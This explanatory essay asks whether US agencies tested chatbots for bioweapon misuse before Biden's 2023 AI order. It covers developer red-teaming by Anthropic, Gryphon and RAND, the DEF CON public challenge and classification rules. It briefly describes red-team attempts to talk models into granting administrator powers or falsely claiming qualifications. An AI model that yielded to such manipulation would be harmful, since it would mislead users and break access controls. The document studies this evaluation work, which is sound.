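In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently briefed "a number of officials within the US government", as well as people at private research institutes. He said all of them found the results disquieting.

Those results came from six months of work with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and Anthropic wanted to know whether the models of the time could supply it. Amodei wrote that they could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Much of his warning was an extrapolation from that finding to models two or three years later.

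Amodei did not say which officials he meant or when they met. He may have been including the April briefing, since Casagrande was presenting work he had done for Anthropic, so the testimony and the box may be evidence of the same contact. Officials at a briefing see only what the developer chooses to show them. They could have asked an agency to repeat the tests, but Amodei did not mention that anyone had.

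Amodei's recommendations suggest that he did not think the government was leading this work. He called fairly urgently for more red-teaming in areas of national security and wrote that it "would be natural for third parties and government to take a lead here". An agency that wanted to test an unreleased version of Claude would have needed Anthropic's help, so he was well placed to know about any such test. He would not have known about officials who used the public version or tested another company's model.

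Amodei also wanted new models to pass safety tests during training and before release, with biology, computer security and radiological materials among the top priorities. He thought Congress should make such tests mandatory. He suggested that NIST oversee the process, because measurement is its main job, and that agencies with other expertise contribute. He named none of the biodefense agencies in his testimony, although he discussed biology at greater length than any other risk.

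Amodei pointed out that Jason Matheny of RAND had raised similar concerns in Senate testimony on 8 March, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Anthropic had also warned the UN Security Council earlier in July. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said the most severe biological dangers might arrive sooner than the two years some witnesses expected, and he called for a new agency to regulate AI.

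The arrangements for passing information to the government were still poor. On the day before the hearing, Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Biden asking for stronger commitments from the companies. According to The Washington Times, AI developers had told his committee that they did not know how best to report malicious activity, such as break-ins to their networks or foreign attempts to misuse their tools. Test results are a different kind of information, but a developer with an alarming result might well have been just as unsure whom to tell. Anthropic, which could present its findings to White House officials and a Senate panel, was probably better connected than most.

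### The July commitments

Four days before Amodei testified, representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced voluntary commitments at the White House. In the text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), the companies first promise internal and external red-teaming for misuse, risks to society and national security concerns, "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas".

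The companies also promised to pay significant attention to a list of dangers, starting with biological, chemical and radiological risk. This included how an AI system might "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for similar risks, and Gryphon had done similar testing for Anthropic. Nuclear weapons were not on the list, although OpenAI's testing had covered them. The drafters may have thought that "radiological" covered nuclear weapons, or may have wanted to leave that more secret subject to the government.

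WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's summary, quotes an accompanying fact sheet in which the White House named biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of the most significant sources of AI risk. White House staff had therefore publicly adopted the concern by 21 July, more than three months before the order.

But the promise to test did not apply to any chatbot then on the market. The commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of that frontier. The order's reporting requirement had much the same limit.

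The commitments set a public standard for what companies should test, but left the testing to the companies and the independent experts they chose. The companies agreed to join a forum for sharing information about dangerous capabilities and to work closely with governments "as appropriate". They also agreed to publish the results of their safety tests, except for details about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. They did not promise to give those details to DHS or any other agency, and the White House had no means of checking their work.

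### The public red-teaming event

The White House also backed a large test of chatbots in August 2023, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. Its science office took part, and three outside groups, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, organized the event. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), Alan Mislove, the office's assistant director for data and democracy, called it the first public event of its kind. He presented it as part of an effort to protect Americans from "harm and discrimination".

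Over two and a half days, 2,244 people sent more than 165,000 messages to the models, according to the organizers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The models came from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In one challenge, participants had to persuade a model playing a company's computer administrator to give them administrator powers. In another, they tried to make a model claim a qualification it could not have, such as a therapist's license. The challenges mostly concerned security, false information and bias, and do not seem to have included biological weapons.

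There were good reasons to leave biology out. A participant who succeeded would have obtained dangerous advice in front of a crowd of strangers, and the organizers wanted to share the conversations with researchers afterwards. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* describes these conversations as the largest semi-public collection of their kind. The format was also unsuitable for biology. Participants sent an average of about 74 messages each, and most participants probably could not have told a correct answer about growing a virus from an invented one.

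The event is good evidence that the White House saw value in having outsiders attack chatbots, and that developers would provide their models for this. It provides no information about biological testing. The same developers might have agreed to a closed session with cleared virologists that summer if an agency had asked for one.

### Gryphon's unnamed government client

The best evidence that an agency did more than hold meetings and make promises is one entry in a sales presentation by the contractor Gryphon. Margaret Rush, Gryphon's chief scientific officer, gave the short talk on 24 October 2023, six days before Biden signed the order, at a meeting of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Her slides, *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (Rush, 2023), describe a project on the risk that people would misuse language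 models for biological attacks and list the clients as "Leading LLM developers; USG; G7 government". USG is a common abbreviation for the US government, and the last client was presumably the government of another G7 country.

According to Rush, Gryphon was working with three leading developers and with "government entities" to find ways of assessing the present and future risks. The project had several parts:

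- Gryphon was writing sets of questions to measure what models knew about biology in general and about biological warfare, and to predict what later models would know.
- With collaborators, it was running a live test of how far models could help adversaries with different levels of knowledge plan and carry out an attack.
- It was defining "Red Lines", levels of capability at which a model's risks would probably outweigh its benefits. Developers would use them to guide how they built and evaluated models.

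Two of these were tests of models, and the red lines would have been of little use without test results. If the US government client paid for the question sets, a federal agency was funding the testing of chatbots for biological misuse before Biden ordered agencies to act.

But Rush described the work for all the clients together, without saying who paid for what. The live test was probably the RAND study, which RAND paid for itself. Gryphon was also writing question sets with several developers, as Casagrande told the Senate six weeks later. The government could have paid for as little as a paper on where to draw the red lines.

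In his Senate statement, Casagrande described work with developers and with RAND but mentioned no government client, though he may not have been free to name one. He also wrote that nobody had yet made a large enough comparison to show how much language models could help an attacker. The government client had therefore probably not commissioned a large experiment of this kind from his own firm, Gryphon, though it could have paid for something smaller.

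On another slide, Rush named the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the health department, as the client for a tool that used language models to identify and answer vaccine misinformation. At least one health agency was therefore already paying Gryphon for work with language models in 2023, but on an unrelated problem. Rush may have identified the client for the biological misuse project only as "USG" because the client wanted to stay anonymous, because several agencies were involved, or to save space.

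Gryphon probably had a US government client for this project. The claim comes from a sales presentation, and companies like to make their client lists look impressive, but Rush was speaking at a meeting of a government agency that could have checked what she said. Her slides do not give the client's name, the date the work began or the amount paid, and they do not identify any model that Gryphon tested for the client. The work could have begun in the spring, after the White House briefing, or only a few weeks before the talk.

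Federal spending records might identify the client, because they normally name the contractor and the agency that pays, but they might not show what the agency bought. Gryphon had advised clients on health, safety and security since 2005, and an agency could have added this project to an older contract with a general description. A classified contract would not appear in the records, and Gryphon's name might be hard to find if it worked as a subcontractor.

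### What IARPA was studying

Rush's slides do not support the idea that IARPA was the unnamed client, although the setting of her talk might suggest it. She was presenting Gryphon's earlier work to show what the firm could bring to a new IARPA program. On her last slide, she invited other organizations to contact Gryphon "about teaming", as firms do before they bid for a contract together. IARPA had therefore probably not yet chosen who would do the research.

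The program, called BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations), was about whether intelligence agencies could safely rely on language models. An analyst might want a chatbot to summarize hundreds of reports, for example, but the summary would be dangerous if it contained invented facts, bias or claims that could not be traced to the right report. Rush said that Gryphon could help to detect misinformation and toxic output, reduce bias and trace statements to their sources.

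She also offered to write lists of threats for particular fields, including health, biology and infrastructure protection, and said that Gryphon's experts had red-teamed several popular models. Biology could have had a place in BENGAL, but the program was about flaws in the answers that analysts receive, which is different from testing whether accurate answers would help an attacker. A model that correctly explained how to grow a dangerous virus would do well on accuracy, even though Gryphon's question sets for biological misuse were meant to detect such explanations.

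IARPA, an intelligence research agency, was studying the weaknesses of language models before the order and had invited a firm with experience in biological red-teaming to speak. This makes it more plausible that someone in the intelligence agencies had also thought about biological misuse, but it is not evidence that IARPA had tested for it.

### The Energy Department

The Energy Department had stronger reasons than any other department to test models for knowledge of nuclear weapons. Much of the science behind a biological attack is in published papers, so an outside virologist can check a chatbot's answers. But US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. A developer that tests its model on bomb design may therefore have no staff who are allowed to know the right answers, while the department's weapons laboratories employ people who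 know them.

This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell what the laboratories were doing. A scientist who found in 2023 that a chatbot had given correct advice on a weapon could not have published the question or the answer, and even confirming the answer might have revealed a secret. Amodei wrote in July 2023 that Anthropic suspected models might be open to misuse in the nuclear field too, which suggests it had not yet studied nuclear risks as closely as biological ones.

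The department's classified report on nuclear threats and its known work with the two leading developers came after the order. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, started testing whether Anthropic's Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear information, as Axios reported that November. In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a project to study how well a model could help both experts and novices with ordinary biology laboratory tasks, such as growing cells. The project addressed the main weakness of the 2023 tests, in which people answered questions or wrote plans but did no laboratory work.

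These projects started about six and eight months after Biden signed the order. The public announcements concern formal partnerships, which take months to negotiate and usually involve a developer that wants publicity, so they don't show whether scientists at Los Alamos or Livermore had already tried the public chatbots on their own.

In a memo on Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) notes that the plan for classified tests had to include safeguards so that others would not misconstrue the tests as "offensive capability development". The United States is bound by treaty not to make biological weapons. If a government laboratory asked a model how to improve a pathogen and then ran experiments to check whether the advice worked, another country could reasonably question the purpose of the work. A company that did the same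 might cause alarm, but it is unlikely to be accused of running a state weapons program.

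## Explanations for the missing record compared

A government laboratory that fears being accused of running a weapons program has a reason to keep its chatbot tests secret, and also a reason not to run any. Either choice would leave no public record of testing, as would more ordinary causes, such as nobody being assigned the work or the chatbot's website being blocked. But each explanation also predicts other things, and some of those predictions fit the agencies better than others.

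| Explanation | What else we should expect |
|---|---|
| No agency had the task | Agencies start work soon after someone assigns it, and do little more than the assignment requires |
| Biodefense staff were focused on hostile states and natural outbreaks | Their documents discuss those threats at length and AI only briefly |
| Agencies had already fixed their budgets | Expensive experiments are missing, but cheap tests are not |
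| Staff lacked AI skills or permission to use chatbots | Agencies hire outsiders, or begin testing when the rules loosen |
| Developers controlled access | Agencies test public chatbots but not unreleased models |
| The models were too weak to matter | Testers find little to worry about, and interest grows as models improve |
| Agencies tested in secret | Contracts, later disclosures or well-informed officials provide hints |

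More than one of these can be true, and the right combination probably differs from agency to agency.

### No assignment, and other priorities

The timing fits well with the explanation that the agencies had no assignment to examine chatbots. The CWMD Office's mission was already broad enough to cover them, but its work on them became visible only after Mayorkas assigned it the report that the order required. The office then did roughly what the order called for, consulting people who knew the models but describing no test of its own. BARDA had no such assignment before or after October 2023, and there is no sign that it tested chatbots in either period.

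A year after the order, Biden was still settling which agencies should do what. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) divided testing among them and described this division as "additional clarity on agencies' respective roles".

But department heads can start such work without an order from the President. Mayorkas set up the Department of Homeland Security's AI task force in April 2023, and Pentagon leaders set up Task Force Lima that August. Either department could have added biological misuse to its task force's subjects. No office was neglecting an explicit duty, because none had been assigned the work, but the lack of an assignment doesn't explain why none volunteered.

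At the Defense Department, the most likely explanation is that the chatbot experts and the biological weapons experts were working on different things. The memo that created Task Force Lima, *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force* (Department of Defense, 2023), describes how the technology can "unlock new opportunities". Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary, later told reporters that most commercial systems weren't yet "technically mature enough" to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI, according to DefenseScoop. She was talking about whether the armed forces could use these systems responsibly, not whether a terrorist could use them. The month Task Force Lima started, the department's biodefense reviewers published a document mainly about foreign weapons programs and natural disease.

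Other priorities are a less convincing explanation for DHS, which has to worry about terrorists as well as hostile states. Eric Hysen told senators in June 2023 that "the risk of adversarial use of AI is real", but that the department's task force was "still early in our work", HSToday reported. DHS had noticed the general risk but showed no public interest in the biological part. White House staff had known about the biological risk since the April briefing, though it is unclear how much they told the agencies.

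### Budgets

An agency that wanted to request money specifically for testing chatbots would normally have had to wait for fiscal 2025, which began eleven months after the order. Biden had sent Congress his fiscal 2023 budget proposal in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and his fiscal 2024 proposal on 9 March 2023, five days before GPT-4 came out.

Participants in RAND's study could spend up to 3,600 hours in total. At an assumed $150 an hour, their time would cost $540,000, not counting the judges or the analysis. An office with a small discretionary budget might have struggled to fund an experiment that large in the middle of a year, although $540,000 is only about 0.03 percent of the Chemical and Biological Defense Program's $1.7 billion.

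Budgets can't explain the absence of small tests. A subscription to GPT-4 cost $20 a month, and the government already employed people who could write the questions and grade the answers. If money had been the obstacle, agencies would have run cheap tests and put off the expensive ones, but the public record contains no tests of either kind.

The Pentagon's budget problem with generative AI concerned the cost of running AI tools for its own use. Radha Plumb, its chief AI official, said that the models depend on "a tremendous amount of compute", and Defense One (2024) reported in July 2024 that her office was working out what this meant for future budget requests. A public chatbot runs on the developer's computers, so the department would not need to supply the compute to test one.

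### AI skills in government

The agencies had little experience with generative AI in 2023. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed AI inventories from 11 agencies and found that the number of generative AI uses they reported rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 (GAO, 2025). The health department's count rose from 7 to 116. In his 2024 memorandum, Biden told the national security agencies to change their hiring policies to address a "shortfall of AI-relevant talent".

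A shortage of AI specialists would have made a good test harder to run, since testers who don't know how to use a chatbot may get little out of it. But a basic set of questions mostly requires biologists, and an agency could have hired Gryphon, as at least one US government client apparently did. Inexperience was therefore more likely to lead to a poor test than to no test, although officials who had never used a chatbot may not have thought of testing one.

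### The 2023 rules on chatbots

Many agencies restricted chatbots in 2023, largely because they feared employees would type sensitive information into them. FedScoop's *How risky is ChatGPT?*, a survey that drew on records requests and answers from officials, found that most large civilian agencies had either written rules or temporarily blocked the technology. The Defense Department had interim guidance, described in DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*, and the armed services could add stricter rules.

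| Agency or service | Date | Rule | Room for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | May 2023 | No generative AI during a review of legal, security and privacy concerns | Exceptions for "compelling" uses |
| General Services Administration | June 2023 | Block on outside tools on government devices | Research and experiments with public information |
| Navy | September 2023 | Commercial models "not recommended for operational use cases" | No general ban stated |
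| Space Force | 29 September 2023 | Temporary ban on using government data in generative AI | Official approval; pilot programs |
| Agriculture | October 2023 | No official use, and none on government equipment | A review board for proposed uses |
| Homeland Security | 24 October 2023 | Four approved tools, for public information only | Open to staff with permission and training |
| Defense | After August 2023 | No outright ban; inputs limited to material approved for public release | Experiments with public models under way |
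| Health and Human Services | Not given | No product excluded across the department | Some limits in subagencies such as the National Institutes of Health |
| Energy | Reported in early 2024 | Temporary block on ChatGPT | Exceptions and a secure test environment |

The explanation fits the CWMD Office best. FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance* reported that Hysen signed DHS's memo on chatbots six days before Biden signed the order. He allowed ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2, but employees had to ask for permission first, according to FedScoop. It is unclear whether employees had an approved way to use chatbots at work before the memo. If they didn't, the office had less than a week to run an authorized test before the order.

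Mayorkas tried ChatGPT before the department had a policy on it. Hysen said that the secretary had used it in his personal life "right after" its release and had asked how it could help the department's workforce. An official at his level could have approved a small test with one email, so the restrictions better explain why junior staff might not have run one than why the department didn't.

Defense Department rules were no great obstacle to testing. Captain Manuel Xavier Lugo, who led Task Force Lima, told DefenseScoop that people were already experimenting with public models to learn more about them, so the department didn't necessarily have to restrict access. Even the Space Force had allowed wide use before its ban. *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Nicolas Chaillan, who designed Ask Sage, a chatbot platform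 for government work. He claimed that about 500 members of the service had used it over six months and that it had 10,000 users across the department. Chaillan had a product to promote, and a Pentagon spokesperson could not verify the total. But even a tenth of that number would have included plenty of potential testers.

The date of the Energy Department's block on ChatGPT matters but is uncertain. On 18 May 2023, Senator John Barrasso asked the department to "immediately block all employee access" to ChatGPT and similar tools (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Barrasso Tells Agencies to Block AI Access*, 2023), so it probably had not done so already. FedScoop's *More federal agencies join in temporarily blocking or banning ChatGPT* confirmed the block in early 2024. The block applied to employees and other users whose computers the department's central IT organization managed,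 so it may not have affected scientists at Livermore. The national laboratories were meanwhile working on their own language models.

The ban on sensitive inputs would have made a biological test difficult. A virologist's best questions are about the steps where attackers usually fail, and the questions themselves can be dangerous. The Navy's acting chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, warned that language models save every prompt they receive, Federal News Network reported. A government expert who typed such questions into a commercial chatbot would have given a private company a record of which problems worried the government most.

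But testers could have worked around this by starting with questions from textbooks and published papers. From July 2023, they could have put more sensitive questions to Llama 2 on a computer with no internet connection. Because Llama 2 was less capable than GPT-4, a reassuring result would have been weaker evidence of safety, but an alarming result would still have been useful.

DHS has since become stricter about commercial AI tools. Murray (2025), in *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*, reported that a new DHS policy barred Coast Guard members from using ChatGPT and similar tools for work and directed them to three federal tools instead.

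### What an agency could test without a developer's help

GPT-4 was available to paying users from 14 March 2023, seven and a half months before the order. An agency could have written 50 questions and asked each one ten times, as Gryphon did for Anthropic, to get 500 answers. At 25 questions per sitting, the limit in the MIT exercise, this would have taken 20 sittings. Two people doing one sitting each per working day could have finished in two weeks. Grading the answers would have taken longer, but neither step would have required OpenAI's cooperation.

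A test of OpenAI's public chatbot would have covered only the version with refusals in place, and OpenAI could change that version at any time, making the results hard to repeat. Formal agreements with developers came later. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) describes the AI Safety Institute's August 2024 agreements with two companies as "first-of-their kind".

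In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, its account of its biological red-teaming, Anthropic urged developers to share their findings with "select government agencies". An agency that asked for more access might therefore have got it, at least from Anthropic.

Lack of access therefore explains why agencies didn't run the most informative kind of test, on unreleased models without safeguards. It can't explain why there is no record of simple tests on public chatbots, which agencies would be expected to have run instead if access were the only obstacle.

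### Were the models too weak to worry about?

This is a reasonable explanation for the first few months. An official who tried ChatGPT in December 2022 could easily have found mistakes and moved on. Casagrande thought his firm would probably have judged the risk low a year before its study.

This explanation becomes harder to defend after March 2023, when OpenAI published its account of GPT-4's tests. Anthropic wrote that its findings on the models of the time "provide warning of near future risks". RAND's null result might have reassured officials, but RAND did not publish it until January 2024, so it can't explain a decision not to test in the summer of 2023. Officials also had no real cases to alarm them, since Walsh wrote as late as March 2024 that nobody had reported an example of biological misuse involving AI.

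An agency that believed GPT-4 was of little use to an attacker would still have had reason to test it. Confirming that belief would have been valuable and would have provided a baseline for later models. In a later article on its red team's work, Anthropic reports that within a year Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on a test of virology laboratory troubleshooting to comfortably beating them. An agency with its own question set from 2023 could have measured that improvement itself.

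### What the classification rules cover

Secrecy is the hardest explanation to test, because the public record would be missing whether an agency kept its tests secret or never ran any. Classification rules at least show which results an agency could have kept secret and why.

President Barack Obama set out those rules in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

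- The official has the legal authority to classify.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information falls into one of eight categories. They include scientific matters related to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction.
- The official can describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

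The condition on ownership skews the public record toward developers' tests. When Gryphon wrote questions for Anthropic, the results belonged to private companies, which could decide what to publish. If Gryphon wrote the same questions for a government client, an official could classify them. Developers also had reasons to publicize their tests, such as showing Congress that they took safety seriously. Comparing published tests therefore probably exaggerates how much more testing the developers did, though it is impossible to say by how much.

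Under Obama's order, officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal an additional connection that meets the standard for classification. An official might classify a list of a chatbot's dangerous answers on this basis. Each answer may come from a public scientific paper, but the list would also show which steps the chatbot gets right, which mistakes the experts caught and which wording gets past the safeguards.

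Lugo described the same problem in DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024). He said that someone who combines several small pieces of information about military operations may learn where a unit will be and when, and he worried that language models could do this very quickly. In February 2024 his team was still writing a guide on how to handle the problem, and another group was working on guidelines for the whole government. An agency that tested a chatbot in 2023 would have had little specific guidance on what to classify, and cautious staff might have withheld everything.

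The rules also limit secrecy. Officials may not classify information to avoid embarrassment or hide inefficiency, and they may not classify basic research with no clear connection to national security. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they should leave the information unclassified. When only a small part of a document is classified, they should put that part in a separate addendum where practicable. An agency could often have kept its questions secret while publishing a general conclusion, for example that GPT-4 gave its testers no more help than a search engine.

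If an official classified a test in 2023 and could not set an earlier date for declassification, the results would normally stay secret until 2033, or for up to 25 years if the official thought it necessary. Key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret longer.

An agency can also withhold work without classifying it. The Defense Department, for instance, kept its interim guidance on generative AI internal because of "certain sensitivities", and the public knows its contents mainly because a spokesperson described them to a reporter. A two-page note on a week of questions to GPT-4 could stay in an office's files for years just because nobody had a reason to release it.

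### Evidence for and against secret tests

The government has kept similar tests secret. The Energy Department had been testing whether Claude would share sensitive nuclear information for about seven months before Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) revealed the work. Anthropic, which told Axios about the tests, believed they were the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. If Anthropic was right, no agency had tested such a model at that level of secrecy before the order, though the company might not have known about work with other companies' models.

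A test on a public chatbot, with no developer involved, could have stayed secret for longer.

Biden's 2024 memorandum seems at first to be evidence against secret biological tests. It required a plan for "future classified evaluations" of chemical and biological threats, due on 22 May 2025, and an Energy Department pilot project, due on 21 July. If the government had already been running a substantial program of this kind in 2023, it probably would not have needed either.

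But such wording does not rule out earlier tests. In the same memorandum, Biden told the Energy Department to "seek to develop the capability" to test models for nuclear risks, when its staff had already been red-teaming Claude for six months. He was probably asking for something larger and more systematic. The memorandum is therefore fairly good evidence against an established biological testing program, but weak evidence against a few small tests. It also has a classified annex, whose contents are unknown.

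Callahan's later statements are mild evidence against secret tests at DHS. She advised the government to leave red-teaming to companies. If her office had already been doing it, she might have avoided the subject in public, but giving that advice would have been odd.

Records requests can sometimes uncover unpublished work. FedScoop used them to get details of chatbot policies at the Agriculture and Interior departments and the US Agency for International Development. It also reported that Agriculture had rated ChatGPT's risk as "high" in an internal decision in March 2023, within four months of the chatbot's release. So at least one department had made an unannounced assessment of ChatGPT, though it apparently covered the risk of letting employees use the chatbot, not what an attacker might learn from it.

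These requests are limited evidence because an agency can withhold properly classified documents. Under Obama's order, it can even classify a document after someone has requested it, if it has never officially released the information and a senior official is involved in the decision. Audits can also miss this kind of work. GAO's auditors counted the ways agencies used AI, and an agency that tests whether a public chatbot could help a terrorist might not list that as a use.

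The government has since become more open about the fact that it tests models in secret. In the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), President Trump told agencies to work together to assess what advanced models can do in cyber operations. The order includes classified benchmarking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Outsiders now know that such tests are supposed to happen, even if they never see the results. In 2023, agencies had no comparable public instruction for biology until Biden signed his order.

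### The argument from silence in numbers

A simple calculation shows how much the missing record should change someone's mind. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates from data.

In a hypothetical group of 100 agencies, 30 tested a chatbot for biological misuse, and each test had a 70 percent chance of leaving no public record. Of the 30 agencies that tested, 21 would then have no record, and neither would the 70 that didn't test, for a total of 91. If we pick one of those 91 at random, the chance that it tested is 21 out of 91, or about 23 percent. The missing record therefore lowers the probability that an agency tested only slightly, from 30 percent to about 23 percent.

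If only 20 percent of tests leave no record, 6 of the 30 agencies that tested would have no record, along with the same 70 that did not test. The chance that an agency with no record had tested falls to 6 out of 76, or about 8 percent.

If p is the chance that an agency tested and u is the chance that a test would leave no trace, the chance that an agency with no trace of testing did test is pu / (pu + 1 − p). The table gives the result for several starting values.

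| Starting estimate that the agency tested | If 20% of tests leave no trace | If 70% leave no trace | If 95% leave no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 7% | 10% |
| 30% | 8% | 23% | 29% |
| 60% | 23% | 51% | 59% |

The right-hand column is close to the case of a secret program. Such a program would almost never leave a public record, so we should expect to find none whether or not it exists. An office that regularly publishes its research is closer to the 20 percent column. It would probably have released a paper or at least mentioned the test in a report, so the lack of a record is much stronger evidence that it ran no test. The value of u should also include the chance that a record exists but searchers have missed it.

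The agencies differ in how likely they were to test chatbots and how likely a test was to become public. BARDA had little reason to test them, so the estimate that it did should start low, and the missing record can't lower it much further. The weapons laboratories had the skills and an obvious interest, but they also have long experience of keeping secrets, so the missing record should lower the estimate for them only slightly. The CWMD Office falls somewhere in between. It testified to Congress and published its report under the order, but its Intelligence Division wrote hundreds of papers that the public never saw.

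The lack of a record is stronger evidence against a government version of RAND's study than against informal testing. Someone in one of these agencies very likely asked ChatGPT a question about a pathogen out of curiosity, and almost nobody would have written that down. An organized experiment with dozens of participants was less likely in the first place, and it would have involved contracts, recruitment and probably some talk.

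Even fairly strong evidence that each agency did not test chatbots can be weak evidence that the government as a whole did not. If five agencies each have an independent 8 percent chance of having tested, the probability that at least one did is 1 − 0.92^5, or about 34 percent. At 23 percent each, it is about 73 percent. The true figures would probably be lower, because the agencies shared many of the same priorities and restrictions, so if one did not test, the others probably didn't either.

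For the government as a whole, Rush's slide is also stronger evidence than the missing record. But she did not name the client, so the slide should raise the estimate for any single agency only slightly.

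## Whether AI developers and the safety community drove the practice

A secret government test in 2022 or 2023 might mean that the government tested first, but it would not explain the public testing that came later, because nobody outside the agency could have learned from it. The usual account credits AI developers and the AI safety community (the researchers, organizations and funders mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI) with driving that public testing. This account combines four claims that need different evidence.

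| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Developers tested first | Dated tests by developers and no earlier test by anyone else |
| Developers' tests led governments to test | Officials who saw the results and acted on them, or rules that copied the companies' practice |
| The safety community led developers to test | Accounts of why companies decided to test, or more testing at companies with closer ties to the community |
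| Without them, nobody would have tested for years | A lack of other people with the means and a reason to do it |

The claim that AI developers drove the practice is the easiest to support. OpenAI began recruiting GPT-4's testers in August 2022. Casagrande of Gryphon wrote that Anthropic, which hired the firm, "originally approached us". No earlier biological test of a chatbot by a government agency has come to light.

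Developers commissioned the first tests, but the testers drew on expertise that public money had helped to build. Casagrande's team had decades of experience in biosecurity, a field in which federal agencies are major customers, and the health department was already paying Gryphon for other work. RAND runs research centers for the government.

### From the companies' tests to the order

There is fairly good evidence that developers' tests influenced the White House. Officials heard about Gryphon's work in April 2023, announced the companies' promises in July and collected the companies' results under the order. The annotated text from CNAS (2023) shows that some wording also carried over. Biden's order defined the models it covered partly by whether they could help non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons of mass destruction. In July the companies had promised to examine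 almost the same list of steps. But the White House published both texts, so its staff may have reused their own language.

Accounts also conflict over who prepared the box of test tubes, which affects whether the demonstration depended on AI developers' testing. If Casagrande prepared it, the demonstration came out of a developer's own program. If Esvelt did, he needed only a public chatbot, and White House officials might have seen the same box even if no developer had tested anything.

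The DNA screening rules in section 4 of the executive order had a much older origin. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains that biosecurity experts had recommended mandatory screening of DNA orders for decades, and that the health department had issued voluntary guidance in 2010. These rules would have made sense without chatbots, unlike the duty to report red-team results, which depended on companies that already ran such tests.

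Developers most clearly influenced government testing at the Energy Department and Commerce, which both worked with companies after the order. Their influence was weak at DHS, where the CWMD Office consulted developers and then advised against government red-teaming.

### Who shaped section 4

In December 2023, *Politico* reported that RAND had played a key part in the order. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the claim in a September 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Cruz wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4, which contains the biological provisions. He added that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott of RAND had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023.

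Cruz was a hostile source who called the order a plan to control speech. He relied heavily on *Politico* for his account of the drafting and asked RAND to supply the details.

RAND described a smaller role. According to the letter, a spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In a September 2025 Fox News story, *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, RAND said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that its researchers had supplied technical expertise when policymakers asked. These statements could all be true if RAND's staff did the drafting without him. The disagreement is mainly about how much RAND's staff wrote.

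The companies had promised to test for biological misuse two months before Alstott testified, so the White House can't have gotten the idea from his testimony. RAND's staff may still have shaped the details. But section 4 covers much besides biology, and neither Cruz nor RAND identified who wrote the biological clauses.

RAND, which was advising the White House, is also hard to place on one side because it had money from both the safety community and the government. Cruz wrote that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much work on AI risk, gave RAND $16 million in 2023, and he noted that RAND operates a research center for DHS. RAND has not named the donors whose gifts helped pay for its chatbot study, so it is unclear whether any of Open Philanthropy's money was used for the study.

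The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported, from documents released under freedom of information law, that Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET while both were working on technology policy for Biden. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main funder, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round.

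Buchanan told the *Washington Examiner* that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and that he took direction only from Biden and his senior aides. The *Examiner* acknowledged that such ties don't prove that donors dictated anyone's views. Its main example of Buchanan's influence was the restriction of chip exports to China, and it did not mention biological weapons. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out.

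Two weeks before Biden signed the order, Lazzaro (2023), writing in *Fortune*, relayed another *Politico* report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new groups linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made preventing an AI catastrophe a priority.

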